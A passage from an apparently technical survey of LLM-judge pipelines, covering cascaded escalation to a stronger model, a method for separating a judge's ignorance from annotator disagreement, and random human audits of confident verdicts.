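Uncertain judgments can also be escalated to another model. Li and colleagues had JEV judge each pair of responses in both orders, accepted its verdict if its confidence reached a preset threshold, and sent the remaining pairs to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 held-out pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, the system escalated 31% and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, and it cost 41% as much. JEV's fee is less than 1% of GPT-6 Astra's, so the escalated pairs must have cost about 1.3 times as much to judge with GPT-6 Astra as the average pair, probably because they needed more reasoning.

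A cheaper judge can help in this way because the two judges are about equally accurate where JEV is confident. On items where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.4%. The benefit depends on how many items fall in that range. The system escalated 25% of the RewardBench pairs but 65% of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

The system escalated 74% of the 570 pairs in a live test on two new workloads, where JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. It matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly and saved a quarter of that model's fee. A team that had budgeted for the 31% escalated in the first test would have had more than twice as many escalations as planned.

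Li and colleagues set the thresholds for the live test with 100 labelled pairs from each workload. In their analysis of the earlier data, choosing a threshold by the accuracy observed on about 100 pairs gave a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Choosing it by a lower confidence bound on that accuracy reduced the risk to about 5%.

This system involves no human review. GPT-6 Astra's verdict on an escalated pair is final, so its errors remain, and it was wrong on about 7% of JudgeBench pairs. The thresholds are meant to match GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a given workload, whatever it is. A team that needs a particular error rate could add a third stage, in which people review the pairs where GPT-6 Astra also has low confidence, and run the fixed-sequence test on the whole system.

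### Whether doubtful items deserve a person's time

An LLM judge can be unsure because it doesn't know the answer, or because the people whose judgment it is supposed to predict disagree about the item. A human reviewer helps in the first case, but in the second, one more opinion does little to settle the disagreement.

Items on which the model has low confidence also tend to divide human annotators more. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each of 600 chatbot comparisons. On average, 90.2% of annotators chose the majority answer on items that the system accepted, compared with 81.5% on items that it left for people. A single reviewer would therefore disagree with the majority nearly twice as often on the items left for people as on the accepted ones.

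Bachar and colleagues address this by having the moderation model identify what is missing. Cases with inconclusive evidence go to senior reviewers, while cases the policy doesn't cover should prompt a policy change. Writing one clear rule can settle hundreds of later items, so it is a better use of an expert's time than repeatedly deciding the same borderline case.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to separate the two kinds of doubt by calculation. The judge predicts $\hat{q}$, the share of experts who would choose each label. A regression on labels already collected estimates how many expert labels that prediction is worth, $w$. If an item already has $n$ expert labels, with counts $c$, the combined estimate of the shares is

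$$m = \frac{w\hat{q} + c}{w + n}$$

The entropy $H$ of this estimate, its total uncertainty, is the sum of two parts:

$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I$$

Here $p$ is the true split among experts. The first part is the disagreement that would remain however many labels the team collected. The second part, $I$, is the judge's uncertainty about $p$, which more labels reduce.

Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two pass-or-fail items, and its prediction counts as much as five expert labels. The first item has no expert labels yet, while the second has five for "pass" and five for "fail". Both have an estimated split of 50–50 and a total uncertainty of 0.69, so a queue sorted by total uncertainty ranks them equally. But $I$ is 0.09 for the first item and 0.03 for the second, where the experts have already shown that they disagree, so the next label should go to the first.

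Lail used 500 simulated three-sided dice, for which the truth is known, to test whether ignorance and disagreement can be told apart. The faces stand for labels, and each die's bias stands for the split among experts. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die, predicted the result of 100 rolls and stated its confidence. The calculation also used up to ten actual rolls per die. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and 0.08 with the true disagreement. The estimate of disagreement had correlations of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the disagreement. The method separated the two fairly well, though total uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.57 with the error.

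The judge's stated confidence was no guide to its error:

| Description of the die | Judge's error (0 to 2) | Stated confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The paper gives two values for directional descriptions, 0.34 in the main text and 0.41 in Appendix C, but the pattern is the same with either. More seriously, the main text describes confidence as calibrated when the judge has nearly complete information, while both of the paper's tables show the opposite. With strong descriptions, the judge's predictions were almost perfect, yet its average confidence was 14.8. Reviewers who started with the lowest confidence would have reached these dice long before the ones the judge knew nothing about. However, the judge was rating its confidence in a predicted distribution, which is a less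 familiar task than rating its confidence in a pass-or-fail verdict.

The second experiment used 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item. Each item started with up to ten visible labels, and each rule picked a tenth of the items to receive more labels. The table shows how much the extra labels reduced the error in the estimated label split, summed over the chosen items.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
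|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing items by ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, which did no better than random selection. But picking the items with the fewest labels did almost as well, and the 0.7 difference is well within the noise. According to the regression, the judge's predictions were about equally trustworthy on every item, so the estimate of ignorance depended almost entirely on the number of labels. Lail's planned main comparison used a related score, which removed 12.7. That score's advantage over total uncertainty was not statistically clear.

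Most review queues start with no human labels, so a team can't rank items by how many labels each has. The method would then depend on identifying which of the judge's predictions to trust, and the ChaosNLI test couldn't show whether it can. These results also measure how well a team learns how opinion is split, rather than how many wrong verdicts it corrects. For factual questions, where careful experts will mostly agree, low confidence is still a reasonable guide to where a reviewer is useful. For matters of taste, a team should first check on a sample whether its reviewers agree on the doubtful items. If they don't, a clearer rubric will probably help more than additional reviews.

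### Checking confident verdicts at random

Every rule in this section leaves the most confident verdicts unreviewed, including the wrong ones. Adding more models does not dependably fix this, because other judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors and panels can be unanimously wrong. The only way to find out how often confident verdicts are wrong is for people to check a random sample of them.

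Suppose a team has 10,000 verdicts and can review 1,000. It could review the 800 least confident and a random 200 of the other 9,200. If 2% of those 9,200 are wrong, the sample will contain about four errors. Correcting those four would leave about 180 errors in place, but the team could use the sample to estimate how many remain. If it finds four errors in the 200 checks, then by the same binomial bound as before, it can be 90% sure that the error rate among the 9,200 is no higher than about 4%.

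These random checks catch fewer errors than reviewing the same number of verdicts from the queue would. If 15% of the next 200 verdicts in the queue were wrong, reviewing those would have caught 30 errors instead of four. A team that only wants to correct as many errors as possible this week should skip the random checks. A team that has promised a certain error rate needs them, because the labelled items used to set its threshold will gradually stop resembling new ones, and the scores alone may not reveal the change. Stricter promises require more checks, and showing an error rate under 1% at 90% assurance takes 230 checks without a single error.

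Reviewers should judge these items without seeing the verdict, as the adjudicator in Li and colleagues' study did, because a confident verdict could easily sway them. A second person should check each apparent error, since some will be the reviewer's mistakes. When errors are this rare, a few careless reviews could double the estimate.

Labels from the ordinary queue can't replace the random checks, because they come only from verdicts with low confidence. A calibration curve fitted to these labels has no data in the range where the system accepts verdicts without review.
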